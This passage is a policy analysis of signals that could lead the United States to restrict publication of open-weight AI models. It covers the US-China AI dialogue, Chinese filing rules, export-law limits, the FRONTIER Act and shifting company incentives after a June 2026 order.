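### Agreement with China, or Chinese limits

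After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reports of the agreement described ways for the two governments to talk, not limits on what developers may publish. A joint statement that mentions model weights, or even a shared test that models must pass before release, would suggest that the talks are moving toward such limits.

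China could also act alone. Graylin and Rosenwasser dispute the claim that China does not regulate AI. They point out that it already requires security assessments and filings for AI services offered to the public, and that developers had filed more than 700 generative models by the end of 2025. That is a fair point about hosted services, but Chinese developers kept publishing weights throughout that period, so the filing rules are not a structured access mandate. It would suggest a real change if Beijing required approval before a developer could upload a model, or if several leading Chinese companies kept their best models on their own servers. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October might lead to either.

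Such limits would remove one of the strongest arguments against an American mandate, that users would switch to a Chinese model. But the limits would also give American developers of open-weight models a chance to win those users. Politicians who see open weights as a way to spread American technology might then be even less willing to restrict them.

### A law that covers publication

The June order achieved its purpose without anyone settling whether it was legal. The government could not count on avoiding that question with open weights, because export law expressly exempts published material. The Commerce Department could try to write an exception to that exemption for frontier models, as it did for gun files. The first public sign would be a proposed or interim rule. If the Senate passed the Remote Access Security Act, the department would gain more control over hosted models but not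 over published ones.

A new statute would be a safer legal basis for a mandate. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that an agency's authority must come from Congress. They also argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still regard limits on open release as a form of prior restraint, so an agency would need proper procedures even if weights are not speech.

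The FRONTIER Act would provide much of this legal framework: a hearing, a court, a definition of catastrophic risk and an official with power over releases. Congress could later extend it from emergency orders to a general rule for models above a certain level of danger. That would be easier than starting from nothing, but legislators who voted for a narrow emergency power might not vote for the extension.

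### A change in companies' interests

The June 2026 order gave companies conflicting incentives. Developers that host their models learned that the government could cut off their customers without warning, so they had reason to want clear rules. Anthropic asked for rules that applied equally to all frontier developers, and later circulated its own draft. According to King & Spalding, leading AI companies also proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the idea with industry. Such a body could set a common standard for releasing weights, but companies that publish weights would probably insist on a say in it.

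But Palantir, an American defence contractor, responded to the order by urging its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate", as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount. A company that has just lost access to a hosted model overnight is unlikely to support a law that would leave it with only hosted models.

The clearest sign of a change would be a large publisher of weights, such as Meta, keeping its best models private and then supporting a rule requiring its competitors to do the same. Nvidia would be harder to win over, because it sells chips to everyone who runs a model. General statements in favour of testing or safety are weak evidence, since companies that disagree about open weights can all sign them. A company's position on a bill that expressly restricts the publication of weights, and its lobbying on the final text, would be much stronger evidence.
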